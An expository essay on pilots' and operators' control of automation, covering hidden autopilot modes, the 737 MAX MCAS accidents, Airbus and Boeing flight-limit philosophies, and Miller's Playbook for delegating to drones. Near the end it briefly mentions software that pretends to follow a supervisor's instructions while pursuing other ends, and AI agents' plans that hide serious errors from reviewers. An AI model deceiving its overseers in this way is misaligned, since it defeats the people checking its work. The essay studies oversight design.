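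The analyst then writes a second model, which contains only the states and rules that a pilot could know from training, manuals and the display. It will be smaller than the first, as it should be. Degani and Heymann illustrate this with a toy machine. The user starts it in state 1 and wants to reach state 5 through state 3, because going through state 2 does something dangerous, such as deploying the thrust reversers in flight. One hidden condition determines whether the machine goes through state 2 or state 3. Another determines whether it makes a harmless detour through state 4. The user has to know about the first condition but can ignore the second, so a good display shows only the first.

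Next the analyst starts the two models in matching states, applies every possible event to both, and compares the resulting states. The models disagree if the pilot's model predicts a different state from the one the machine is in, if the machine can make a change that is missing from the pilot's model, or if the pilot expects a change that the machine will not make.

More exactly, let *s* and *t* be two states of the machine that look the same to the pilot, and let next(*s*, *e*) be the state that follows *s* after event *e*. The design passes the test if, for every such pair and every event, next(*s*, *e*) and next(*t*, *e*) are equivalent for the pilot's task, meaning that the pilot doesn't need to tell them apart. The cruise control fails because "on" and "on, set and overridden" look alike, but lifting the foot leads to a different speed in each.

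A failure can have two causes, which need different remedies. If pilots don't know the rule, a better display won't help, because they couldn't connect what it showed with what the machine does. More training won't help pilots who know the rule but can't see whether its condition holds.

### An autopilot that may or may not obey

The autopilot in the paper climbs to an altitude that the pilot sets in a window on the control panel. Suppose the aircraft is at 5,000 feet, and the pilot sets 9,000 and engages vertical speed mode, which makes the aircraft climb at a chosen rate. Before the aircraft reaches 9,000 feet, at 7,000 feet in this example, the autopilot switches by itself to capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off along a curve. At 8,500 feet, an air traffic controller tells the crew to go back down, and the pilot sets a lower altitude.

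| State of the autopilot | Event | What happens next | What the pilot can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed, climbing towards 9,000 ft | Aircraft reaches 7,000 ft | Capture mode begins | That capture will begin, but not at what height |
| Capture, now at 8,500 ft | Pilot changes nothing | Aircraft levels off at 9,000 ft | The levelling off |
| Capture, now at 8,500 ft | Pilot sets 8,000 ft | Aircraft descends and levels off at 8,000 ft | Either a descent or a continued climb |
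| Capture, now at 8,500 ft | Pilot sets 6,000 ft | Aircraft keeps climbing, with no altitude at which to stop | Either a descent or a continued climb |

In both of the last two rows, the pilot turns the dial to an altitude below the aircraft, but the results are opposite. The result depends on a hidden condition, the altitude at which capture began. If the new altitude is above that point, the aircraft goes to the new altitude, but if it is below, the autopilot drops the capture and the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely.

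A crew reported such an event to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme for pilots. They were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when a controller cleared them down to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the autopilot was already in capture mode and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed, and no warning sounded. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude. At that rate, climbing those 2,000 feet would have taken between six and seven minutes, during which both pilots presumably believed they were descending or about to.

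Degani and Heymann write that the rule was in neither the manual nor the airlines' ground training, and that practically no pilot knew it. Even a pilot who had been taught the rule would need to know the height at which capture began in order to apply it. That height varies with the rate of climb, the altitude and the acceleration, and the display doesn't show it in advance or keep it afterwards. A pilot would have to watch for the mode to change and read the altimeter at that instant, on every climb, in case a controller later changed the instruction.

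Experience would not help much either, and might mislead the pilot. Suppose the aircraft climbs more gently the next day and capture begins at 8,200 feet. A pilot who set 8,000 feet the day before and saw the aircraft descend to it now sets 8,000 again, but this time the aircraft keeps climbing.

So the designers would have to change the display or the autopilot. They could show the height at which capture began, but pilots would have to compare two numbers in their heads, often when they are busy. An indication of whether the aircraft will capture the new altitude would be more useful, and it would restore some of the control that pilots were supposed to have, without new controls on the panel.

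According to Degani and Heymann, some pilots who ran into the problem blamed themselves for not paying attention. Others reported a fault and demanded that a mechanic repair the autopilot, which always passed its checks because it was working as designed. The first group probably trusted the autopilot more than it deserved, while the second had reason to stop trusting it.

### What the method leaves out

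The method finds confusions that could happen but does not estimate how often they will. The evidence for the altitude example is extensive simulator work to build and validate the models, plus one incident report. This is enough to show that the trap exists, but an airline deciding whether to pay for new displays would also want to know how many climbs are affected.

It also assumes that pilots notice what is on the display. Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested this with active airline pilots in a simulator. The error they studied involves a dial that sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate in another. On some aircraft, a setting of 3.3 can mean either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute. At a normal approach speed, 3.3 degrees is only about 800 feet a minute. French investigators considered a mix-up like this a likely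 explanation for the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people.

During one simulated approach the autopilot was in the wrong mode, and ten of the twelve pilots did not notice before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. They had instruments on the panel and projected in front of the windscreen. A display can thus pass the Degani–Heymann test, because the information is there, even though most of its users miss it. Twelve pilots are a small sample, but this is a poor result for professionals who were monitoring an approach.

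Formal models also represent the pilot's knowledge as fixed. Barshi, Degani and two colleagues later wrote that it decays without practice and gets worse with fatigue and stress, when people focus on one thing and miss others. A design that passes the test for a rested pilot fresh from training could therefore fail it for the same pilot at the end of a long night.

### What airline pilots do and what they want

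Degani also watched pilots at work. *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, by Degani, Shafto and Olson, reports on 60 flights of Boeing 757 and 767 aircraft. Observers recorded every change in the autopilot's modes and every change they could see in the operating environment. These records are a much better basis than accident reports for saying how pilots use automation, because pilots make most of their choices on ordinary flights.

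The analysis used canonical correlation to look for patterns linking flight conditions to the pilots' actions. This method finds a weighted sum of each of the two sets of variables, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, so it can find several patterns in the same data. The weights are not counts of how often pilots chose each mode or took over by hand.

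Such patterns show when pilots change modes, but not why. Suppose pilots near an airport tend to switch from the programmed route to a simple heading mode. They may want closer control, or an air traffic controller may have sent them off the route, which makes the simple mode the easiest way to comply. The records would look the same in either case. In *Modes in human-automation interaction*, Degani and Kirlik (1995) drew on a field study of people such as pilots, controllers and technicians to propose reasons why operators change modes, but they presented these reasons as hypotheses.

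Degani and colleagues did not measure what operators want in any of this work. They recorded behaviour during flights, based their formal models on the logic of the machine and the pilot's task, and inferred what crews in accidents believed from flight data and voice recordings. Their findings are consistent with a wish to stay in control, but also with a simpler wish not to be surprised.

Other researchers did ask pilots, as in the airline survey on consent, and Hutchins (1999) examined pilots' attitudes to cockpit automation. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that hardly any pilots would want to go back to traditional instruments, although some complained of confusing modes. This is a reporter's impression, but it fits the pattern of wanting both automation and control fairly well, because the pilots wanted to keep the automation and some objected to not understanding it.

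Earl Wiener, who observed crews when airlines first introduced automated flight controls, found that they wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how it had got into its current state and what it would do next. Pilots would want this information even if their job were only to watch.

Pilots may also step in too rarely. *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* describes pilots who rely too much on automation and are reluctant to intervene, which in effect gives the automation their authority. This seems to conflict with the idea that pilots always want control. They may say they want final authority but rarely use it on ordinary flights with automation that is nearly always right.

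### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues used the idea of comparing models to analyze a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

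The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and its nose tended to rise more easily in some steep or slow manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to make the control column feel as it did in the older model, on which the MAX's certification was based. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only with the wing flaps up and the autopilot off. In both accidents, the sensor on the captain's side gave false readings, and MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

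Pilots adjust the stabiliser, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to push or pull on the column constantly. They can do this with a thumb switch that runs an electric motor, or by turning a wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables. The autopilot and the automatic speed trim system can run the same motor, and if either fails, it may drive the stabiliser too far. As a safeguard, a switch under the cockpit floor stops the motor when the pilot moves the column against the trim, for example by pulling back when a faulty autopilot is pushing the nose down.

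MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the floor switch, which stopped the motor whenever the pilot pulled back, would have stopped MCAS every time. Boeing therefore disabled the switch while MCAS was active. As a result, a pilot who felt the nose going down and pulled back would stop the motor if the autopilot was running it but not if MCAS was, and nothing in the cockpit showed which it was.

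Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism. The machine follows fixed rules, but someone who cannot see a condition in those rules cannot predict the result. This case has the same structure as the altitude capture and the cruise control, but with much less time to recover. The Lion Air crew could not have recalled the missing condition from memory either, because they did not know that MCAS existed.

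### Lion Air flight 610 step by step

The crew's trouble began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began rattling the control column to warn of a stall. It normally runs briefly and stops when the pilot corrects the problem, but this time it continued throughout the flight. Messages then warned that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different altitudes and airspeeds.

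The 737 has separate sensors and computers for each pilot, and the crew has to work out which side is right. Barshi and colleagues think fear and noise made this harder, since both reduce the working memory people need for complex problems. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond at first and then had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it.

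The first officer suggested raising the flaps, which is normal after take-off, and the captain agreed. Neither knew that raising them armed MCAS. When the nose went down, the captain had the flaps lowered a little and trimmed the aircraft back. MCAS could not act with the flaps down, so the flight could have landed safely if they had stayed down. But the flaps went up again, and the voice transcript contains no discussion of it.

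For several minutes the captain kept control by using the thumb switch to bring the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down, 21 times in all. He never said what he was doing, and may not have been fully aware of it with the column shaking. Then he asked the first officer to fly. The aircraft was in trim when the first officer took over, but he did not use the thumb switch enough to offset the next activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

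In a narrow sense, the crew had the means to overcome MCAS. The thumb switch worked, and two cutout switches could have disconnected the electric trim. Indonesian investigators found that another Lion Air crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 didn't understand the fault well enough to know to do the same. The captain had been using the thumb switch successfully, but he handed over the controls without explaining his method.

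The second accident happened even though Boeing had told airlines about the danger after the first and pointed pilots to the procedure for stopping it. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew of flight 302 used the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying very fast and out of trim, and they could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They seem to have switched the electric trim back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

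Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could have closed the gap by displaying the active mode prominently, adding an alert or educating crews. The Ethiopian accident is some evidence against relying on education alone, because the crew seems to have known what to do but could not overcome the air loads on the stabiliser. A comparison of models would not easily reveal this kind of lost control.

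The analysis also benefits from hindsight, as its authors acknowledge. Someone who already knows that the floor switch mattered can draw a small diagram of it. Before the accidents, a team checking the whole aircraft would have had to model that switch along with many other functions, and recognise its importance among any other mismatches they found. If their model had assumed that the sensor was always accurate, the mismatch might have looked harmless, because MCAS would then act only in rare manoeuvres. Comparing the models would have given Boeing a chance to see the problem, but might not have prevented the crashes.

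### Who should have the last word at the limits of flight

Boeing meant MCAS to change how the aircraft felt to fly and did not present it as a limit on what pilots could do. Boeing and Airbus have disagreed since before MCAS about whether computers should impose such limits.

Airbus has given its aircraft hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. The pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity or raise the nose far enough to stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but its controls only become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, and a pilot who pushes harder can exceed it.

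The case for firm limits is that they let a pilot react quickly and completely. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft to the steepest climb it can safely make. Without such limits, the pilot has a few seconds to judge how hard to pull, and may climb too gently or stall the aircraft. The pilot gives up the authority to exceed the limits but gains more effective control over where the aircraft goes.

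Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that only the pilot can judge when the aircraft must be damaged to keep it from hitting the ground. They often cite a China Airlines 747 that rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet above the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out with forces of about five times gravity, roughly twice the design limit, which bent the aircraft, but they landed it. A defender of firm limits can reply that the computers would have stopped the aircraft from rolling over, and both arguments may be right.

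The 2009 landing of a US Airways A320 on the Hudson River offers evidence for both sides too. American investigators found that the limits let the captain pull the stick fully back just above the water without any risk of stalling. They also found that the computers had softened his last nose-up commands, so the aircraft hit the water with its nose somewhat lower than he was asking for.

Firm limits also work properly only when the data behind them is accurate. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia twice pitched sharply nose-down because its computers had accepted false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. More than a hundred people were injured. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but at first this seemed to have no effect. The same type of false reading also occurred in the accidents involving the 737 MAX, made by Boeing, whose philosophy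 is the opposite of Airbus's.

The dispute is hard to settle by comparing accident totals, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many ways besides their limits. The case for giving pilots the last word seems strongest when sensors may be wrong, and the case for firm limits seems strongest when the pilot has only a second or two to act. In both designs, pilots need to know when the computers will carry out a command as given and when they won't. The 737 MAX did not meet this need, even though its maker favoured pilot authority. *Alert! The Appearance of Moded Input Devices in the Modern Airliner Cockpit* describes a wider trend in which throttle levers, yokes and switches that once always worked the same way now depend on context, and in some conditions are disabled, do something else or have their commands overridden.

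Airbus's limits depend on the flight computers' mode. If the computers lose reliable data, they remove some of the protections and leave more to the pilot. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers removed the protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the stick back and largely held it there, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. With the protection working, the same pull on the stick would not have caused a stall.

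## The Playbook: giving orders to drones as a coach calls plays

### Four or five people for one drone

The helicopter associate had to infer what its crew was trying to do, and the pilots corrected it when it was wrong. For drones, Miller and Funk instead designed a system in which the operator states the intention first and the machine works out how to carry it out. They called it the Playbook, after the collection of rehearsed moves that a sports team shares.

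*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) starts from a staffing problem. Each military drone then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, all fully occupied with steering it and running its sensors, often by joystick. DARPA, which funded part of the work, wanted one person to control five or more armed drones in a realistic simulation. Each drone would then get at most a fifth of one person's time, a reduction of at least 95%.

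Better joysticks would not save that much time. The operator would have to stop making most of the decisions about each flight, and the designers wanted to do this while still giving the operator a say.

The Playbook's designers took their model from team captains. In American football, the quarterback plays in the attack and directs it by calling a play. A play is a short name for a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary", in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run in any number of patterns, but if the quarterback runs with the ball instead, the play is no longer a Hail Mary, however much ground the team gains.

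### What delegation requires

Delegation means giving a task to a subordinate, human or machine, with limits on how it may be done, while keeping authority and responsibility. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists what it requires:

- The supervisor remains responsible for the result and keeps enough authority to match.
- The supervisor can give detailed instructions or loose ones, as the situation demands.
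- The subordinate knows the work well. The more it can do, the more the supervisor can hand over.
- The supervisor knows what the subordinate cannot do, and gives closer instructions where there is doubt.
- Both share a language that is easy to use, works when time is short, and can express tasks, goals and limits directly.
- Each order marks out a limited space of authority within which the subordinate may decide.

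The more an order leaves the automation to decide, the less work the operator has to do. An order that specifies everything takes about as much thought as doing the job, while a very loose one takes a moment but gives up most of the control. Wanting to stay in control still conflicts with wanting to use the automation, but the Playbook lets the operator choose a balance for each order, according to how much time there is and how much the details matter.

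Knowing the subordinate's limits is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The airline pilots whose autopilot kept climbing past the altitude they had set also had a capable subordinate, but hardly any of them knew the rule it was following.

### From an order to a flight

The shared language is a task model, like the one in the helicopter. In the drone version, a "ground attack" always includes flying in, attacking and flying out. It may also include suppressing air defences, for which the model lists three methods. The model records which steps must come before others and which details someone has to fill in. So when an operator orders a ground attack, the software can work out, much as a trained pilot would, that it still needs a target but may choose the route.

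The operator works with this model through an interface. The prototype described in 2002 was for planning on the ground before a flight. The upper half of the screen showed the plan so far, and the area below showed the available aircraft, the aircraft already chosen and a map. The operator clicked on a type of mission, marked the necessary points on the map and then added as much or as little detail as they liked.

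While the operator is still working on the plan, a planner checks whether it can succeed with the fuel, time and aircraft available, and can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the planner fills in whatever is missing by splitting each task into subtasks until the control software can carry them out. It must either follow everything the operator specified or report why it cannot.

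During the flight, an event-handling component adjusts the plan from moment to moment and passes instructions to ordinary control software, which moves the flaps and points the sensors. Some decisions can't be made before the flight. Miller and colleagues imagine a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, which would be useless because the right setting depends on conditions a fraction of a second earlier. In this design, software makes most of the decisions left for the flight.

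The designers also decide in advance how detailed an operator's orders can be. In one application the operator may be able to set a speed, and in another only a destination. The operator cannot control decisions below that level. The designers sometimes kept decisions from the planner that it might have been capable of making, such as the choice of a target.

### Five kinds of instruction

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. The examples here are invented and involve a drone that photographs a dyke after a flood.

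| Instruction | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get clear photographs of the whole dyke | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Take off, fly to the dyke, photograph it, return | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Things to avoid | Do not fly over the village | Avoid them if possible, or report that it cannot |
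| Things to include | Photograph the pumping station too | Include them if possible, or report that it cannot |
| Priorities | Sharp pictures matter more than a quick return | Get the best result it can by that standard |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something goes wrong. If fog covers the dyke, a drone given a plan can complete it by flying the route, photographing only fog and returning, but a drone given a goal isn't finished until it has clear photographs or has reported that it can't get them.

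Priorities are useful when a supervisor has to give orders long before anyone knows what will happen. Miller's example is a system that allocates capacity on a battlefield communications network. A commander might set one rule that gives requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, and another that gives them 0.8 if they come from a reconnaissance task, use a certain satellite and go to a certain division. The system checks the most specific rules first and applies the first one that fits. If several commanders have an interest in a request, a superior's rules can set an upper or lower limit on its importance or count towards a weighted average.

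This kind of instruction also gives the operator the least idea of what the machine will do. There is always a best available option, however bad, so the machine never has to report that it has failed.

None of Miller's systems accepted all five kinds of instruction. The drone prototypes took plans and things to include, and the communications system took priorities. Goals and prohibitions had not yet been added, although Miller expected them to need only modest changes. Prohibitions may be the most valuable kind for operators who want to keep final authority, because they rule out the results an operator would be blamed for and leave everything else to the machine.

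### One survey flight, ordered twice

Miller's 2005 paper gives the example "Overfly target", in which a drone takes off, flies through a series of waypoints to a target, photographs it and returns. The illustration below is based on that example. It uses invented numbers and assumes a complete Playbook that accepts all five kinds of instruction.

The dyke is 20 km from the base and 6 km long, so the direct flight is 20 + 6 + 20 = 46 km. Drone A can fly 60 km and drone B 80 km. A standing rule requires every drone to land with a fifth of its range unused, which limits A to 48 km and B to 64 km.

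In the brief version, the operator selects "Overfly", marks the dyke on the map and presses "Finish Plan". The planner chooses drone A, since 46 km is within its limit, and sends it straight there and back.

In the detailed version, the operator asks for drone A but forbids it to fly over a village on the direct route. The operator also sets a minimum height of 100 metres, asks for a photograph every 50 metres and prioritises sharpness over speed. Going around the village adds 5 km each way, bringing the total distance to 56 km. The planner reports that drone A cannot do this without using its reserve. The operator could allow the drone over the village or use drone B, and chooses drone B.

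| Decision | Brief order | Detailed order |
|---|---|---|
| Which drone | Planner | Operator, after the planner rejects the first choice |
| Route | Planner | Operator excludes the village, planner sets the waypoints |
| Height | Planner | Operator sets the minimum, planner chooses above it |
| Photographs | Planner | Operator sets the spacing, planner sets the timing |
| Sharpness or speed | Planner | Operator |
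| Corrections for wind | Event-handling component | Event-handling component |

Given the brief order, a drone flies over the village, and the operator will have to answer any complaints about a route they did not choose. The detailed order prevents this only because the operator thought of the village when giving it.

Real orders could be almost as short as the brief one. In the 2002 prototype, an operator could make as few as five selections and get a workable plan for several aircraft to put an airfield out of use. The selections were presumably the mission type and four required points: a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Miller and colleagues expected better planning software to lower the number. But the figure covers only what the operator has to enter, not the time needed to read the resulting plan and decide whether it is any good.

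### Is the operator really in charge?

Miller and colleagues claim that a person can be in charge of what a team of drones does without directly controlling every action. The claim easily holds for control over how much the machine does, because the operator can stop planning at any point and hand over the rest. This makes the Playbook adaptable automation, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to do the flying.

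Who has final authority is less clear. As Miller described in 2005, early Playbooks submitted their plans for approval either before or during execution. Approval beforehand corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where nothing happens without the operator's consent. If the drone is already flying the plan, the operator can only interrupt it, and an operator busy with four other drones may not read it until the flight is half over.

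Miller therefore proposed letting the supervisor set the machine's authority separately for each subtask. The machine could act with full authority, act and then report what it had done, act unless the supervisor overrode it, or wait for approval. With less authority, it could only recommend a plan, criticise the supervisor's plan, or do nothing. A drone might need approval to take off but be free to choose its route. The same levels would apply to equipment. The software could use a company's own drone freely but would have to ask for the battalion's. Policy would fix some settings, such as requiring a person to approve every release of weapons.

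This is more precise than setting one level of automation for the whole system. But Miller also pointed out that a person with the power to override may not be able to step in quickly enough, and that stepping in might make the system unstable. He left these problems to the supervisor, who "might need some assistance".

It seems fairer to say that an order puts the operator in charge of the results it specifies. The operator who gave the brief order was in charge of whether a drone photographed the dyke, but of the flight over the village only if they knew the planner would take the direct route. Managers of people are in much the same position, except that a human pilot might have thought of the villagers without being told.

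The early papers offer little evidence on how operators would feel about this. The 2002 paper credits delegation with better awareness, more even workload, greater acceptance and even improved health, but it cites a paper that was still under review and later acknowledges that the researchers had not yet built a simulation good enough to test such benefits. Experiments with Playbook interfaces came later. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, studied the same problem with expert German Air Force pilots, using a planner that combined separate ways of commanding single vehicles, teams and swarms.

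A remark at a US Army conference suggests that delegation may not satisfy people for long. Breaking Defense, which agreed not to name participants, quoted an expert on a programme aiming for drone swarms that need no attention after launch. The expert said that when AI controlled virtual swarms in simulations, the humans constantly wanted to interrupt. The published remark included no figures, and the people may have had good reasons to interrupt.

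### Plans that look sound

A diagram of the Playbook labels the planner's output "provably correct plans". Such a proof can cover only what is in the model. If a radio mast is missing from the map, a route through the mast will pass every check, and the plan will look as tidy as a good one. An operator who made five selections has not worked through the route and has little reason to suspect it. Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a computer's decisions also applies here.

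Written plans by AI agents have a similar weakness. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* describes plans that often run to more than 50 or 100 lines and are usually fine. Occasionally one contains a serious error deep in the text, and the reviewer misses it because everything around it is so convincing. The essay attributes this more to the interface than to the reviewer. A Playbook plan, laid out as a diagram of tasks with a map and a timeline, should be easier to check, though that would need testing.

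The Playbook's designers have a partial answer. The operator can inspect the plan in as much detail as time allows and take back choices, and the planner reports an order that cannot work, such as one for a target beyond the aircraft's range. In 2014 Miller added that the machine should warn the pilot before starting a play that would run the fuel down to the minimum, and ask the pilot to confirm an order that would probably destroy the aircraft. These checks would catch many mistakes, but only those involving dangers someone had put into the model, so they would not catch the mast.

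Miller also treats delegation as a kind of contract, in which the supervisor agrees not to blame a subordinate that stays within the limits it was given. The subordinate isn't responsible for noticing that the order itself was a mistake, although it would help if it did. This is a reasonable way to judge the machine, but it makes the operator responsible for anything the order didn't rule out, including things the operator never thought of.

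He gives one reason to trust a machine more readily than a human stranger. Machines, "to date at least", had never tried to make a supervisor believe they were following instructions while they pursued other ends. The argument fails for any software that misleads its users.

### When no play fits

A play covers only the situations its designers foresaw. The 2002 prototype offered three types of mission, and operators could not yet add their own. In principle, an operator whose situation fits no play can assemble a plan from smaller tasks, but that takes time, and an unexpected situation in flight may leave very little. Ordering a drone to "reconnoitre" an area is quick, but it allows the drone to take any path at any speed, which may be wrong for that area.

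Human teams manage because they share more than their plays. A quarterback who cannot throw the pass may run with the ball instead, because everyone knows that the team wants to gain ground. A captain does not have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, even though doing so might help the play succeed. Miller calls this shared background of rules and priorities a "backplane". Some machines have a limited version of it, such as drones that return to a set point when they lose the control signal. The standing rule about unused range in the survey example would be another.

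Miller concedes that giving machines a full set of such assumptions is extremely difficult, and that his earlier account of delegation was somewhat too optimistic. The background rules save effort because nobody has to state them, but the operator may misunderstand them for the same reason. When a drone loses the signal and abandons its survey to fly home, as it was designed to, an operator who has forgotten the rule will think it has disobeyed, much as the autopilots with hidden conditions seemed to.

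### The effort of giving orders

Miller acknowledges that delegation can create more work than it saves, as it can with a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate. Very detailed instructions amount to programming, which requires the person to foresee every contingency.

In an invented example, an operator runs five drones on 56-minute flights and gives each drone one order. Detailed orders of four minutes each take 20 minutes, or 36% of the flight time. Brief orders of 20 seconds each take less than two minutes, or 3%. If the operator also spends two minutes checking each finished plan, the total rises to 54% with detailed orders and 21% with brief ones. With brief orders, most of the work is then checking plans, so a quicker way of calling plays would save little time. Counting the five selections therefore measures only part of the work.

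Miller replies that the operator chooses how much effort to spend, and that careful design and testing with users should keep that effort low. Choosing also takes effort, so many operators might give brief orders out of habit, even for flights where the details matter.

He also argues that delegation has worked throughout history, particularly in war. In that history, people mostly delegated to other people, who could use their own common sense to interpret a vague order. It supports the idea that operators would find delegation natural, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a machine can be a good subordinate.

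### Why the operator cannot see everything

Because brief orders leave so much to the machine, one remedy is to show the operator what it is doing and why, which designers call transparency. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that transparency makes no sense if it means showing everything, because in most circumstances people cannot be aware of everything the automation is doing and why and still save mental work. The experiment in which a transparent display increased army aviators' workload supports this, although the aviators had to read about only a few tasks at once.

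Miller proposes instead that the order determine what the machine reports. He compares the operator to a senior anaesthetist supervising several colleagues. The anaesthetist wants to review their plans at the start, hear brief updates, and be interrupted only for significant departures from the plan. Agreeing on the plan first makes later messages shorter because both sides already know what should happen.

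In the survey example, drone B flies 56 km at a kilometre a minute. Without any message, the operator can expect it to reach the dyke after 25 minutes and turn for home after 31. The drone has to report only if it falls behind, changes its route or fails to get the photographs. It could also report that an expected event has not happened, such as the turn onto the planned route that Korean Air Lines flight 007 never made.

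*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the American research institute Data & Society, similarly advises companies that build AI agents to let users set limits on an agent before it starts work, and to choose what to show according to the field, the task and the user.

Selective reporting works only if the software can detect a departure from the plan. The plan contains times, so the software could report that strong winds had delayed the drone. But if the operator had marked the wrong dyke on the map, the software could not report the mistake, because the drone would be following the plan. An operator watching the pictures come in might notice within a minute, but would have less attention for the other four drones.

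## Experiments on who should set the level of automation

The Playbook lets the operator decide how much of each task to hand over, as Miller and Parasuraman recommended. Other researchers wanted the machine to set the level, since an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help. The two groups overlap. Parasuraman and Miller each worked on experiments with both adaptable automation, which the operator adjusts, and adaptive automation, which adjusts itself.

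Operators who set the level of automation themselves might perform better as a result, or they might only feel better. Ratings of trust and comfort can't distinguish between the two, so the useful experiments also measured performance.

### Competence, workload and unpredictability

In 2005 Miller, Funk and colleagues described a trade-off among competence, workload and unpredictability, building on Funk and Miller's earlier argument about helicopter associates. Competence is how well the person and the machine together do the right thing across all the situations they meet. Workload is the effort the operator spends managing the automation. Unpredictability is how often the machine does something the operator did not expect, even if it was the right thing.

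Either the operator or the machine has to detect that the situation has changed and adjust the automation. In adaptable automation the operator does this, which adds workload. Adaptive automation adjusts itself, which makes it less predictable. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the same choice for soldiers who supervise robots.

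An example with invented numbers compares how much of the operator's time each arrangement takes. Suppose the situation calls for twelve changes of level an hour. The operator takes 20 seconds to choose and make a change, or 8 seconds to approve one that the machine proposes. When the machine makes the changes alone, a quarter of them surprise the operator, who spends a minute each time working out what has happened.

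| Who sets the level | Changes made | Operator's time per hour | Surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed level) | 0 of 12 | None | 0 |
| Operator (adaptable) | 12 of 12 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Machine, after the operator approves | 12 of 12 | 1.6 minutes | 0 |
| Machine alone (adaptive) | 12 of 12 | 3 minutes | 3 |

Surprises also take time to sort out, so unpredictability adds to the operator's workload. Adaptive automation saves time only if the average time spent on surprises per change is less than the time needed to make a change by hand. Here a surprise takes 60 seconds to sort out and a manual change takes 20, so fewer than a third of the machine's changes can be surprising. If half were surprising, the operator would spend six minutes an hour sorting them out, compared with four minutes setting the level by hand.

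The table's figures, which make approval look undemanding, apply only if the operator is free to answer. They also depend on an operator who sets the level noticing all twelve occasions to change it. An operator who is too busy to notice four of them makes only eight changes, and competence falls.

### Robots playing capture the flag

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple Playbook with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised a team of robots against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the interface, participants could call plays, which started automated behaviours, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

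| Experiment | What the participants faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opponent that might attack or defend, unpredictably | The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions |
| 2 | Interfaces with plays, manual control or both | Performance was best with both, and workload ratings rose slightly |
| 3 | Eight interfaces, with four or eight robots | Flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight |

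The second experiment fits the trade-off well. Participants who could mix plays and manual control got better results but reported a slightly higher workload.

The eight interfaces in the third experiment differed in what Miller calls abstraction and aggregation. An order is more abstract if it leaves more of the steps to the subordinate. For example, telling an assistant to get you to Los Angeles on Monday is more abstract than telling them which website to use and asking for a non-stop flight. Aggregation refers to the resources an order covers, which in RoboFlag meant one robot or several.

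The result with eight robots is a problem for the Playbook, because DARPA had wanted one person to control five or more drones. With both teams doubled in size, participants had half as much time for each robot, and the number of possible encounters between a robot and an opposing robot rose from 16 to 64. Participants may have had no time to choose between ways of giving an order, or the plays may have been too simple for the larger game.

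Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a computer simulation of the operator's work as a network of tasks. The simulation's results closely matched the measured differences in workload between interfaces. A simulated operator has no feelings about being in charge, so these differences probably came from how much work each interface required.

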